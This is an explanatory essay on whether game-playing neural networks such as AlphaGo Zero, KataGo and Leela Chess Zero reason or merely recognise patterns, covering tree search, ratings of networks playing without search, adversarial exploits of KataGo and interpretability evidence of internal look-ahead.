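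If the search had stopped after seven simulations, it would still have chosen A. The lower a move's prior, the more simulations it takes to overcome it. If C's prior had been 0.01 and A's 0.69, the program would have needed roughly a hundred simulations before it tried C. Search can therefore correct the policy network, but how long that takes depends on the priors the network assigns.

MCTS also differs from minimax, which values a position by its best move alone. Here minimax would value the position at +0.5, while the average over the sixteen simulations is only about +0.18, because nine of them went to worse moves. As the search continues, C gets a growing share of the visits and the average rises towards +0.5. In theory, the averages in a game like Go converge on the minimax values if the search runs forever.

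### How AlphaGo Zero learns from its own searches

AlphaGo Zero begins with random weights, so its priors and values are useless at first. It improves by playing against itself. In the AlphaGo Zero paper by Silver and colleagues, the program runs a search of 1,600 simulations before every move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. For the first 30 moves of a game, it picks moves at random in proportion to their visit counts, to vary the games. After that, it plays the most visited move. It also adds random noise to the priors at the root of the search so that moves with very low priors may be tried.

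For each position $s$, the program stores the search's visit counts, converted to probabilities $\pi$, and the eventual result $z$, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. Training then adjusts the network, whose outputs for $s$ are the move probabilities $p$ and the value $v$, to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a) \log p(a)$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the value towards the game's result, and the second pulls the move probabilities towards the search's visit counts.

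In the worked example, the visit counts 5, 4 and 7 become the targets 0.31, 0.25 and 0.44. The network's own probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which make the second term 1.47. If the network matched the targets exactly, that term would fall to its minimum of 1.07. After enough training on positions like this one, the network would rate C highest before any search began.

The next search starts from better priors and values, so the same 1,600 simulations find better moves, which become the training targets for the next network. This is amortised search, in which the program runs slow searches during training so that the network learns to give something close to their answers immediately. Jang stresses that each position gets a corrected move as its target, even in games that the program lost. If the program learned only from results, it would have to work out which of several hundred moves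 had decided the game.

The search doesn't always improve on the network, though. Jang explains that if the value estimates are bad, the search will choose worse moves than the policy network would have picked alone. This can happen when programs always resign lost games early, because the network then sees too few finished positions to learn how games end. The rules of Go determine the true winner of every finished game, which provides a reliable check on the value estimates. Language has no comparable rule for scoring an answer, which is one reason the method has transferred poorly to it.

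After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played better than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after three days it beat that version by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same architecture on human games. This network was better at predicting human moves, but that evidently did not make for stronger play, since AlphaGo Zero beat the player built on it within the first day of training.

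### What each version dropped

The programs after AlphaGo kept the combination of network and tree search, and each did without something that its predecessor had needed.

| Program | What it dropped | What its programmers still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | (starting point) | Human games, hand-made features of positions, rollouts, the rules, tree search |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games, hand-made features, rollouts, separate policy and value networks | The rules, the board's symmetries, tree search |
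| AlphaZero (2018) | The symmetries, tuning for each game, test matches between new and old networks | The rules, tree search |
| MuZero (2019) | The rules inside the search | Legal moves in the current position, results of real games, tree search |

The first AlphaGo still used rollouts alongside its value network and averaged the two estimates. This combination won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of the two. Rollouts became unnecessary once the networks improved.

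*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes AlphaZero, the program that Sutskever named. AlphaZero used the same algorithm to learn chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), with a separate network trained for each game. The rules of Go still apply in the same way when the board is rotated or reflected, and AlphaGo Zero used this symmetry to get eight training examples from each position. AlphaZero did not use it, because chess has no such symmetry, but still won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero.

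In chess, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, while Stockfish, then a champion program, examined 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 of their 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Its selective search resembled that of the grandmasters de Groot studied, although it still examined far more positions than any person does.

All of these programs used the rules to work out which position follows from which move. MuZero learns to do this itself. According to Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, it has three learned parts:

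- a representation function $h$, which turns the board into a list of numbers, the hidden state: $s^0 = h(\text{board})$;
- a dynamics function $g$, which takes a hidden state and a move and computes the next hidden state, with any points scored on the way: $r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$;
- a prediction function $f$, which gives move probabilities and a value for a hidden state: $p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$.

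MuZero searches through these hidden states without setting up a real board. A hidden state need not record where the stones are, because training only requires that it lead to accurate predictions of the policy, the value and any points scored, over five imagined moves. MuZero still receives the legal moves in the current position, but inside the search tree it relies on what it has learned about which moves never occur.

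MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength at Go and matched it at chess and shogi. Its learned model also worked well in Go searches of up to ten seconds, although it had trained on searches of about a tenth of a second. MuZero also set a new record on 57 Atari video games, but extra search helped much less there and stopped helping at about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the learned model was less accurate in those games. So a program can search without being given the rules if it can learn a good enough substitute for them.

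### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in Seoul. On move 37 of the second game, it played a shoulder hit (a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone) on the fifth line from the edge. Silver explains that Go players learn from childhood to play this move only on the third or fourth line, and that some onlookers suspected the operator had made a mistake. The stone later proved valuable in the fight for the centre, and AlphaGo won the game.

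After the match, Google, which owns DeepMind, put the chance that a human would play this move at 1 in 10,000. The figure almost certainly comes from AlphaGo's policy network, although Google attributes it only to "our data". That network supplied the search's priors and was trained to predict human moves, so a prior of 0.0001 would mean a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing the move. Silver and colleagues had also trained a stronger policy network through self-play, but found that the one trained on human moves worked better inside the search. They suggest this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, while the stronger network concentrated on a single best one.

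Under the selection rule, a move with a prior that low gets very little bonus. With $c = 2$, an untried move with a prior of 0.0001 has a bonus of only 0.02 after 10,000 simulations. AlphaGo's settings differed, but the prior can't explain why the program chose move 37. The search must have visited the move often because it rated the resulting positions highly, as it did for C in the worked example. A network that only imitated human players would almost never have played it.

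DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that the move changed his mind about AlphaGo, which he had thought of as merely a machine. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he said. But the 1 in 10,000 figure measures how unusual the move was for a human, not how good it was. Google gives the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which AlphaGo lost. Silver says that AlphaGo hadn't predicted Lee's sequence and misjudged the position after it. Before the match, the team had found that the program developed a "delusion" of this kind in about one game in five. A low prior may have kept the search away from Lee's move for too long, though Silver doesn't name this as the cause.

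### Are these systems networks at all?

Silver and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), a psychologist, rejects that description in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*. He points out that DeepMind's programmers built in tree search instead of leaving the program to learn it from its games. They also built in the rules and a network design suited to patterns that can appear anywhere on a board. He sees the result as a hybrid of deep learning and older symbolic methods, and as evidence for building the right structure into a machine from the start.

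In support, Marcus points to DeepMind's earlier system for Atari games, which had no tree search and no built-in rules. He suspects that DeepMind tried it on Go and saw it fail, but he offers no evidence. People, by contrast, probably *learn* to think "if I go there, and you go there". *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) likewise faults AlphaZero for being unable to learn the idea of tree search, which humans can learn.

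Sutskever can reply to this objection that his premise concerns the network playing with the search switched off. The objection would threaten his argument if his evidence were the strength of the whole program. A hybrid's win over the world champion wouldn't show that its neural network can reason, because the hand-written search may have done the reasoning. Silver describes an early test of the network alone. His team had a bet on whether a network with no search could beat a player of dan rank, the grade of a strong amateur, and the network won.

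That answers Marcus on play but not on training, since AlphaZero's network learned from the output of a built-in search. DeepMind's first Go networks are a clearer case because they learned to choose moves without any tree search, by training on human games, though the people who played those games had done some searching themselves.

MuZero weakens the objection further, because its search uses a learned model instead of built-in rules. Schrittwieser and colleagues also found that it played Atari games well using the policy network alone, and suggest that the network had learned to "internalise the benefits of search". The Atari result is limited evidence against the objection, because search adds little in those games anyway. MuZero's programmers also still wrote the tree, the selection rule and the backup step by hand. Marcus is right on his central point that tree search did not emerge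 from learning in any of the four programs.

Later work has weakened another of Marcus's criticisms, that such a system might need retraining from scratch for a board of a different size. Jang reports that KataGo, a later open-source program, trains on several board sizes, and that what a network learns about judging small boards carries over well to large ones. Marcus's broader point about flexibility still holds, because a person can also answer questions about a position or try to lose on purpose.

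### Which parts consider possibilities, and which judge at a glance

Fridman's "stepwise consideration of possibilities" describes the tree well. MCTS counts as search even in the narrow sense, and changing one score can change the move it chooses. If C had returned −0.5 instead of +0.5 in the worked example, the final counts would have been A 7, B 8 and C 1, and the program would have played B. Each simulation also builds on earlier ones, since the results so far determine where the next one goes.

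The priors and values are quick judgements, each produced by one forward pass of the network. The search program has no information about how the network arrived at its rating of 0.1 for C, and it can outweigh that rating only with further evaluations, which are also quick judgements. A search of 1,600 simulations therefore systematically combines up to 1,600 quick judgements about different positions.

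In some cases, a single pass through a network replaces a comparison that a program could make step by step. Jang notes that a program could do without the policy network by evaluating the position after each legal move, up to 361 of them, and turning the values into probabilities. The policy network gives a similar ranking in one pass. Self-play training extends this substitution by training AlphaGo Zero's network to produce in one pass what 1,600 simulations found before, so a later version may reach without search an answer that an earlier version needed search to find. The training rewards the network only for matching the answer, so the network could get there by recognising patterns or by some look-ahead of its own.

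## How well the network plays without search

In 2017 Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero's network, without search, in a tournament. It chose each move from a single forward pass, while the full versions of AlphaGo had five seconds per move to search.

| Player | Searches during play | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | Yes | 4,858 |
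| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | No | 3,055 |

The network alone trails AlphaGo Fan by only 89 points, which gives it an expected score of 0.37. AlphaGo Fan searched before every move and ran on 176 graphics processors, so this is a remarkable result for a single pass. Against AlphaGo Lee, which is 684 points ahead, the network could expect to win about 2 games in 100. Against AlphaGo Zero, which is the same network with a search on top, the gap is 2,130 points:

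$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{2130/400}} \approx \frac{1}{211{,}000}$$

Nobody has checked this by playing 211,000 games. Elo ratings for players this far apart are estimated from games against opponents of intermediate strength. Small errors in those estimates can change the final odds a lot, but no plausible error would close a gap of 2,130 points.

The first AlphaGo's policy network also played well without search. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, reports that the network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source program that uses MCTS. That win rate corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points. Pachi's developers rate it at 2 dan, a good amateur grade, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022). A network trained only to predict human moves won just 11% of its games against Pachi, which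 puts it about 360 points behind. AlphaGo's network had also learned from games against itself, and *Learning to Play* attributes much of the difference to this extra training.

### Amateur, professional or superhuman?

People who know Go well disagree about how strong these networks are without search, and descriptions can vary even within one paper. Wang and colleagues call KataGo's network without search "competitive with top professionals", then comparable to a top-100 European player, and in an appendix a weak professional. The appendix gives the measurements from two methods.

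The first method uses ranks on KGS, an online Go server. Three bots that ran a KataGo network without search ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th there, among people who mostly belong to Europe's top 100. Online ranks are rough evidence of strength. People concentrate less than in tournaments, and some cheat by consulting a program. They can also play a bot repeatedly until they find a weakness, and the bot never adapts.

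The second method works down from a program that is clearly stronger than any human, using the ratings of the website goratings.org:

1. The program ELF OpenGo, with 80,000 simulations per move, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. Wang and colleagues assume that it would also win at least 90% of its games against the top-ranked player, whose rating was 3,845. That puts it at about 4,245.
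2. A later version of ELF OpenGo was about 150 points stronger, and the original KataGo roughly matched it. That gives the original KataGo about 4,395 with 80,000 simulations.
3. Cutting the original KataGo's search to 1,600 simulations costs it about 834 points.
4. A newer KataGo network without search won 27 of 3,200 games against the original KataGo with 1,600 simulations, so it is about 823 points weaker still.

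Subtracting both gaps from 4,395 leaves 2,738, the rating of a weak professional. At that rating, the network would beat the world's top player about once in 590 games. The first step of this estimate is the least certain, because 20 straight wins are consistent with a true win rate as low as 83%.

KataGo is superhuman as people normally use it, but its network alone is not. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo reaches a rating of about 3,063 with eight simulations per move, which would place it among the world's top 500 players. It becomes superhuman somewhere above 128 simulations, and with 512 it reaches about 4,500.

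Some other networks do play at amateur level without search. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) tested their network QZero without search on an online platform, where it settled at 5 dan. They estimate its Elo at 2,000 to 2,100, compared with about 2,200 for the first AlphaGo without tree search and 3,600 to 3,800 for top professionals. They describe QZero as comparable to AlphaGo, but it is comparable only to AlphaGo without search.

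The 3,055 rating for AlphaGo Zero's network is on DeepMind's own scale, so we can't compare it directly with human ratings. Both scales rely on games against people, though, and AlphaGo Fan, rated only 89 points higher, beat a professional. AlphaZero's network, the one Sutskever named, was probably about as strong in Go, because it learned in nearly the same way and the full program, with search, was slightly better than AlphaGo Zero.

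Sutskever's claim that such a network beats "99.9% of all humans" is easy to satisfy if read literally, because most people have never played Go. In 2020, a player could be worse than nearly eight million people and still be better than 99.9% of humanity. The more interesting claim, that the network beats 99.9% of people who play Go, is very likely also true for a network of professional strength, since professionals are a tiny fraction of all players. Premise 2 therefore holds for the best Go networks, where "well" means about as well as a weak professional.

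### A chess network trained on 15 billion evaluations

The most detailed study of a network imitating a search, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), is about chess. It introduced a dataset called ChessBench, made from 10 million games that people played on the website Lichess, which contain about 530 million positions. Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program at the time, spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position and estimated the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion labels, which would have taken about 24 years to compute one at a time.

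Ruoss and colleagues then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict these labels. Their largest version has 270 million adjustable numbers and 16 layers. It takes a position and one legal move as input and outputs a probability for each of 128 ranges of winning chances. To choose a move, a short program runs the network on every legal move, about 30 on average, and plays the one with the highest expected chance of winning.

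Comparing the scores of all the legal moves is still a search, though it goes only one move deep and skips the opponent's replies. Ruoss and colleagues call this play without explicit search. Their comparison also includes two policy networks that output a move after a single pass, which makes them a stricter test of premise 2. One is from AlphaZero and the other is from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero.

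| Player | How it chooses | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network | One pass | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network | Scores every legal move | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, full program | 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network | One pass | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network | Scores every legal move | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, full program | 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
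| ChessBench transformer | Scores every legal move | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, the transformer's teacher | Search, 50 ms per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

Search adds 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's policy network and 566 to Leela's. The transformer trained by Ruoss and colleagues is 412 Elo points behind its teacher, Stockfish, and would score about 0.09 per game against it. They acknowledge that they have not fully distilled Stockfish into a network, and leave open whether a larger network would do it.

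AlphaZero's policy network is the weakest player in the table, although Sutskever singled out AlphaZero's network for its strength at Go. The network's design may be part of the reason. Its layers combine information from neighbouring squares. Monroe and Chalmers (2024) point out in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* that this suits chess less well than Go, because chess pieces often act across the whole board. How well a network plays without search therefore depends on the game and the architecture, even when the training method is the same.

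In the study's best-known result, the transformer reached a rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs there was only 2,299. The researchers suggest three explanations for the gap. People tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and sometimes avoid losing. People and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. The transformer also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more reliably than people do.

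The rating also needs some caveats:

- All of the games against people were blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes. This costs people much of their calculation and costs the network nothing.
- The player had some help. If the five best moves all seemed to win with over 99% certainty, the program checked with Stockfish and, if Stockfish agreed, played whichever of them Stockfish liked best. A separate rule kept it from stumbling into a draw by repetition.
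- About 14.7% of the test positions also appeared in the training data, mostly from openings. This may flatter the network's accuracy on those positions, but memory can't explain the puzzles, because only 1.33% of their starting positions were in the training data.

The help from Stockfish hides the fact that the network can fail to finish a won game. The training labels treat a forced mate in three and a forced mate in five as equally certain wins. The network also evaluates each position with no record of its earlier plans, so it can start one winning plan and switch to another on the next move without completing either. A program that searches could follow both plans to the end and find the shorter one.

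Ruoss and colleagues also tested the effect of depth by comparing smaller networks with the same number of weights but different numbers of layers. The network with 2 layers solved 54.7% of the puzzles, the one with 16 solved 81.3%, and 32 layers brought no further gain. The researchers suggest that a deeper network may have room for more steps of a search-like computation, but it could also recognise more complex patterns.

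### What the newer chess networks can do

Leela's developers have since improved how well their networks play with a single pass. Monroe and Chalmers' 2024 network was rated 2,347 with one pass and 2,385 when it evaluated every legal move. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings of 2,374 and 2,466 for that network's successor under the same two conditions. Both studies fix the ChessBench transformer at 2,299, so the ratings are roughly comparable. With one pass, the successor outperforms the transformer using about one fifty-sixth of the computation per move.

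Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), who work with the same Leela network in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, call its strength "master" rather than "grandmaster", which seems right given the evidence. The only ratings from games against people come from online blitz, where ratings run well above those in ordinary tournaments. The only other games against people they found were a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2,100. Nobody has tested any of these networks at the slow time controls used in serious chess.

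Chess puzzles also show where a single pass through the network begins to fail. In a "mate in $N$" puzzle, the player can force checkmate in $N$ moves, and the network solves it only if every move it picks keeps the forced mate.

| Forced mate in | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 98.8% |
| 3 moves | 92.6% |
| 4 moves | 77.2% |
| 5 moves | 58.0% |

Part of this decline is unavoidable, because a longer puzzle has more moves to get wrong. We can roughly correct for this by estimating how often the network finds the first move. After a correct first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four, which the network solves 77.2% of the time. If the puzzles are otherwise similar, the network finds the first move of a mate in five about $58.0 / 77.2 = 75\%$ of the time. The same calculation gives 83% for a mate in four and 94% for a mate in three. So the network still gets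 worse at choosing a move as the win gets further away. We would expect this if it could look only a limited distance ahead, but also if long mates resembled familiar patterns less closely.

Puzzle scores and playing strength can move in opposite directions. When Miłosz and colleagues trained the network further on puzzles alone, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by 258 points. The extra training made it better at finding a winning tactic when one exists but worse in other positions.

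### Did search only move into training?

Most of these networks learned from search. AlphaGo Zero's network learned to match the visit counts of its own searches, the ChessBench transformer learned from Stockfish, and the newest Leela network learned from games in which an earlier network searched 600 positions per move. AlphaGo Zero's 29 million training games, at about 250 moves per game and 1,600 simulations per move, used more than ten trillion simulations. A critic can therefore say that amortised search only moves the search from play to training, and that any consideration of possibilities happened during training.

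This objection doesn't affect premise 2, but it could undermine Sutskever's conclusion. If the search program did the reasoning in advance, the network's good play might show no more reasoning than a student shows by correctly using a formula that someone else derived.

About 85% of ChessBench's test positions were absent from its training data, and the network still evaluated new positions well. But it may have done so by recognising patterns, and the results don't rule that out.

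Another reply is to train a network without any search, and this is what Liu and Wang did with QZero. Their network estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each move $a$ in position $s$. During self-play, it picks moves at random with a preference for high values. If a move leads to position $s'$, training shifts its value towards

$$r - \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward, which is zero until the game ends, and $\pi(a' \mid s')$ is the probability that the opponent replies with $a'$. (The full formula also has a term that encourages variety.) In words, a move is worth whatever the opponent's position after it is not worth. No program tries out continuations before a move, either in training or in play. QZero still reached 5 dan after five months on seven graphics cards, and was still improving.

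QZero's result shows that a network can learn to play Go at a good amateur level without copying a search. It doesn't show that a network could reach professional strength this way, because QZero is rated about 1,000 points below AlphaGo Zero's network, even allowing for differences between the rating scales. The gap might come from search or from computing power, since DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors just to generate AlphaZero's training games.

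QZero's training formula passes information backwards from the ends of games to earlier positions, much as minimax does, but it does so over millions of games. A critic could therefore call the training a search, but a person's learning from experience would then count as search too, and the objection would apply equally to human players. The first AlphaGo's policy network is another partial counterexample, since it also trained without tree search and still beat Pachi.

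Miłosz and colleagues took the Leela network, which had learned from search, and trained it further through self-play without search. Its rating rose by about 17 points at best, and they warn that this figure may be too high because they picked the best of many training settings. So a short period of training without search adds little to a network that has already learned from so much of it.

### How much training replaces a search

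If training can take the place of search, we can ask how much training replaces a given amount of search. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own sides of a diamond-shaped board. Hex has simple rules, and an existing program plays perfectly on boards of up to 9×9, so the ratings have a fixed maximum. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, saved 2,800 versions of them at different stages of training, and had them play about 700 million games.

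With the size of the search fixed, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points until play was close to perfect. Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move on the 9×9 board. Each tenfold increase in training computation made up for about a fifteenfold cut in search, down to a single position, which amounts to using the network alone.

For example, suppose a network plays with a search of 64 positions, and we want it to play equally well without searching. Since $\log 64 / \log 15 \approx 1.54$, we need about $10^{1.54} \approx 34$ times as much training. That takes a lot of computation, but the developer does it only once, while a search takes computation on every move.

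This rate surprised Jones, who had expected that much less computation would be needed during play. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's choices in every position that might come up.

Nobody knows whether Go follows the same rate. Without search, KataGo's network is 1,107 points below the world's top player, and if the rate did hold for Go, closing that gap would take about 160 times as much training. This estimate is rough because small Hex boards are far simpler than Go, and because Jones measured the 500-point gain in networks that used search. But it suggests that more training may be enough to close the gap, and that a single pass through the network isn't inherently limited to the level of a weak professional.

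Strength also rose smoothly in Jones's experiments, with no sudden jump that might suggest a network had learned a new way of reasoning.

### Strong programs with a beginner's blind spot

A player with a high rating can still consistently misjudge one type of position, and Wang and colleagues looked for such a weakness in KataGo. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

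Wang and colleagues' first adversary beat KataGo's network without search in 99.9% of games, though it was trained with only about 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won on a technicality, by leading KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game when the scoring rules favoured the adversary. After they gave KataGo a simple rule against early passing, this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

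Wang and colleagues trained another adversary against the protected version, which exposed a more serious weakness. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. They say a human would avoid KataGo's mistakes. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and its estimate often didn't reflect the danger until one move before the capture.

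More search helped, but surprisingly little. These are the results against KataGo without the rule about passing:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already far stronger than any person at 4,096 simulations, and at ten million a single move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. The extra search probably has little effect because it relies on the same network to evaluate positions. If nearly every simulation returns a certain win, nothing steers the search towards the few moves that would save the ring.

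The adversary is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle because they give each player a single number. "Better than 99.9% of humans" therefore applies to ordinary games against people who don't know the trick.

A Go expert on the team also learned the attack by studying the adversary's games, and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS without any help from a computer. The expert won even after giving the bot nine free moves, and a human professional given that head start would almost never lose. Other players have since beaten several other leading programs in the same way, so the weakness is not unique to KataGo. Wang and colleagues also cite a study by Timbers and colleagues, whose program beat a copy of AlphaZero in 90% of games when the copy played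 without search and in 65% when it used 800 simulations.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network using just 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it began winning again with a slightly different version of the same trick. It won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move and 17.5% when KataGo used 100,000. They think that much more training of this kind might eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit.

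This is good evidence that KataGo's network has not learned the general idea of a surrounded group. A person who understands why a group dies when it runs out of empty neighbouring points can apply the idea to a ring as easily as to any other shape. The network seems to have learned something that works for the shapes common in its own games, which fits Sutskever's remark that a network solves its task in the easiest way possible. This counts against the network on the new-cases standard.

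Losing to the adversary does not show that the network never considers future moves, because a player can look far ahead and still misjudge the positions it finds. KataGo's search program is designed to consider future moves, and KataGo still lost most of its games to the adversary when it ran ten million simulations.

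## Whether the network looks ahead within a single pass

Researchers can't tell from results alone whether a network looks ahead, so they have begun to examine what happens inside it during a forward pass. Most of this work is on chess, particularly the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, which plays strongly without search.

### Rules of thumb, look-ahead and search

When a policy network picks a strong move, at least three different processes could be behind it:

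- *Rules of thumb.* The network picks up features of the present position, such as a knight that could attack the king and queen at once, and favours moves that usually work there. Nothing inside it stands for a later move.
- *Look-ahead along one line.* Some of the network's activity stands for a later move, such as the rook move that gives checkmate after a sacrifice, and the choice of the present move depends on it.
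- *Search.* The network's activity stands for at least two lines of play, each with some kind of score, and the choice depends on which score is higher.

These processes lead to different predictions:

| Process | What researchers should find inside | What should happen when they interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of thumb | Features of the present position | Disturbing the squares of future moves has no special effect |
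| Look-ahead along one line | A later move | Disturbing that information makes the right first move less likely |
| Search | Later moves in several lines, with a score for each | Lowering one line's score shifts the choice to another line |

The last row is complicated by the fact that a policy network, read literally, satisfies the narrow sense of search even if all its scores come from a rule of thumb. It always finishes by scoring every legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest score, so there are alternatives, evaluations and a choice. A more useful test is whether the scores of rival moves depend on what would happen *after* those moves.

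### Probing and patching

*Probing* tests what information a network contains. Researchers run the network on many positions and record its internal activity as lists of numbers. They then train a simple model, the probe, to predict some fact from these numbers, such as the square a rook will move to two turns later. If the probe succeeds on new positions, the information is there. The probe might compute part of the answer itself, so researchers also train a second probe on a copy of the network with random weights and measure how much worse it does.

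A successful probe doesn't show that the network *uses* the information. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its outputs far in advance, but the task requires no planning.

*Activation patching* tests use. In chess it works like this:

1. Take a position and make a second version with one small change, such as a missing pawn, that makes a different move best.
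2. Run the network on both versions and record its activity.
3. Run it on the original again, but overwrite one small part of its activity, such as the numbers for one square in one layer, with the recording from the altered version.
4. Measure how far the probability of the right move falls.

If it falls a lot, the choice depended on information in that part of the network. Two related methods are *ablation*, which sets part of the activity to zero, and *steering*, which pushes the activity in a chosen direction.

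### A future move inside Leela's network

Leela's network suits these methods because it keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. Components called attention heads carry information from one square to another, and an attention weight sets how much passes between each pair. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a version with 15 layers of 24 heads each.

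They count each player's moves separately. In one of their puzzles, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6 (the first move). Black has to take it with a pawn (the second move), and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4 (the third move). If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the first move.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a smaller, weaker version of it did not. They excluded puzzles the weaker network could solve because rules of thumb might be enough to solve those. For patching, they similarly chose small changes that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network.

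They measured the effect of patching in log odds. If a move has probability $p$, its log odds are

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a move's probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues measured the largest effect of patching any other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, which obviously matter. These maxima averaged 0.55, enough to cut a move's probability from 50% to 37%.

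They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's target square back to the first move's. Setting the attention weight between those two squares to zero, one of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the right move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

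Finally, a probe identified the third move's target square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. So the network contains information about a future move, and the patching results show that its choice depends on what it stores on that move's square, which means it looks ahead internally.

The network seems to work out some consequences of a move it hasn't made, though h4 could also matter because it belongs to a familiar pattern. The network may have learned that a knight sacrifice works when a rook can reach the h-file, and it would then need information about h4 without representing a rook there. One experiment makes this explanation less likely. Some of Leela's attention heads follow the moves of a particular piece, for example from a square to all the squares a rook could reach from it. Jenner and colleagues blocked information from leaving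 the third move's target square through the heads for the piece that would move there. In the example, this cuts off information about what a rook on h4 would attack, although no rook stands there yet. The right move's log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

The filtering limits how far this result generalizes. Jenner and colleagues chose the 22,500 puzzles, 2.5% of the original set, because look-ahead was likely there, and they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Requiring Leela to solve the puzzle excludes cases where it looked ahead along a wrong line. The filter also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the first move went to, compared with 47% before filtering, and the effects are weaker in the other puzzles.

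Jenner and colleagues also say that they looked for only one line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several. Their study is good evidence that Leela looks ahead, but it provides almost no evidence about whether Leela searches.

### Longer lines and rival lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined both questions with the same network. Cruz used probes and found some information about moves up to the seventh, the player's own fourth move. Accuracy was lower for more distant moves, and for the seventh it was low, though still better than with random weights.

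How much a later move matters depends on the type of puzzle. Patching the fifth move's target square had a strong effect when the opponent had answered both the first and third moves by capturing the piece that moved, but hardly any effect when the fifth move captured the piece the opponent had just moved. The head that Jenner and colleagues found also carries information back from the fifth move's square, and it seems to respond to the same pattern of captures whether it comes early or late in the line. This suggests that the network reuses a general mechanism instead of using a separate one for each depth.

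To look for rival lines, Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which Leela gives two first moves a probability of about one half each. Call the lines that begin with these moves A and B. Patching the target square of B's *third* move often made A's *first* move more likely, and vice versa.

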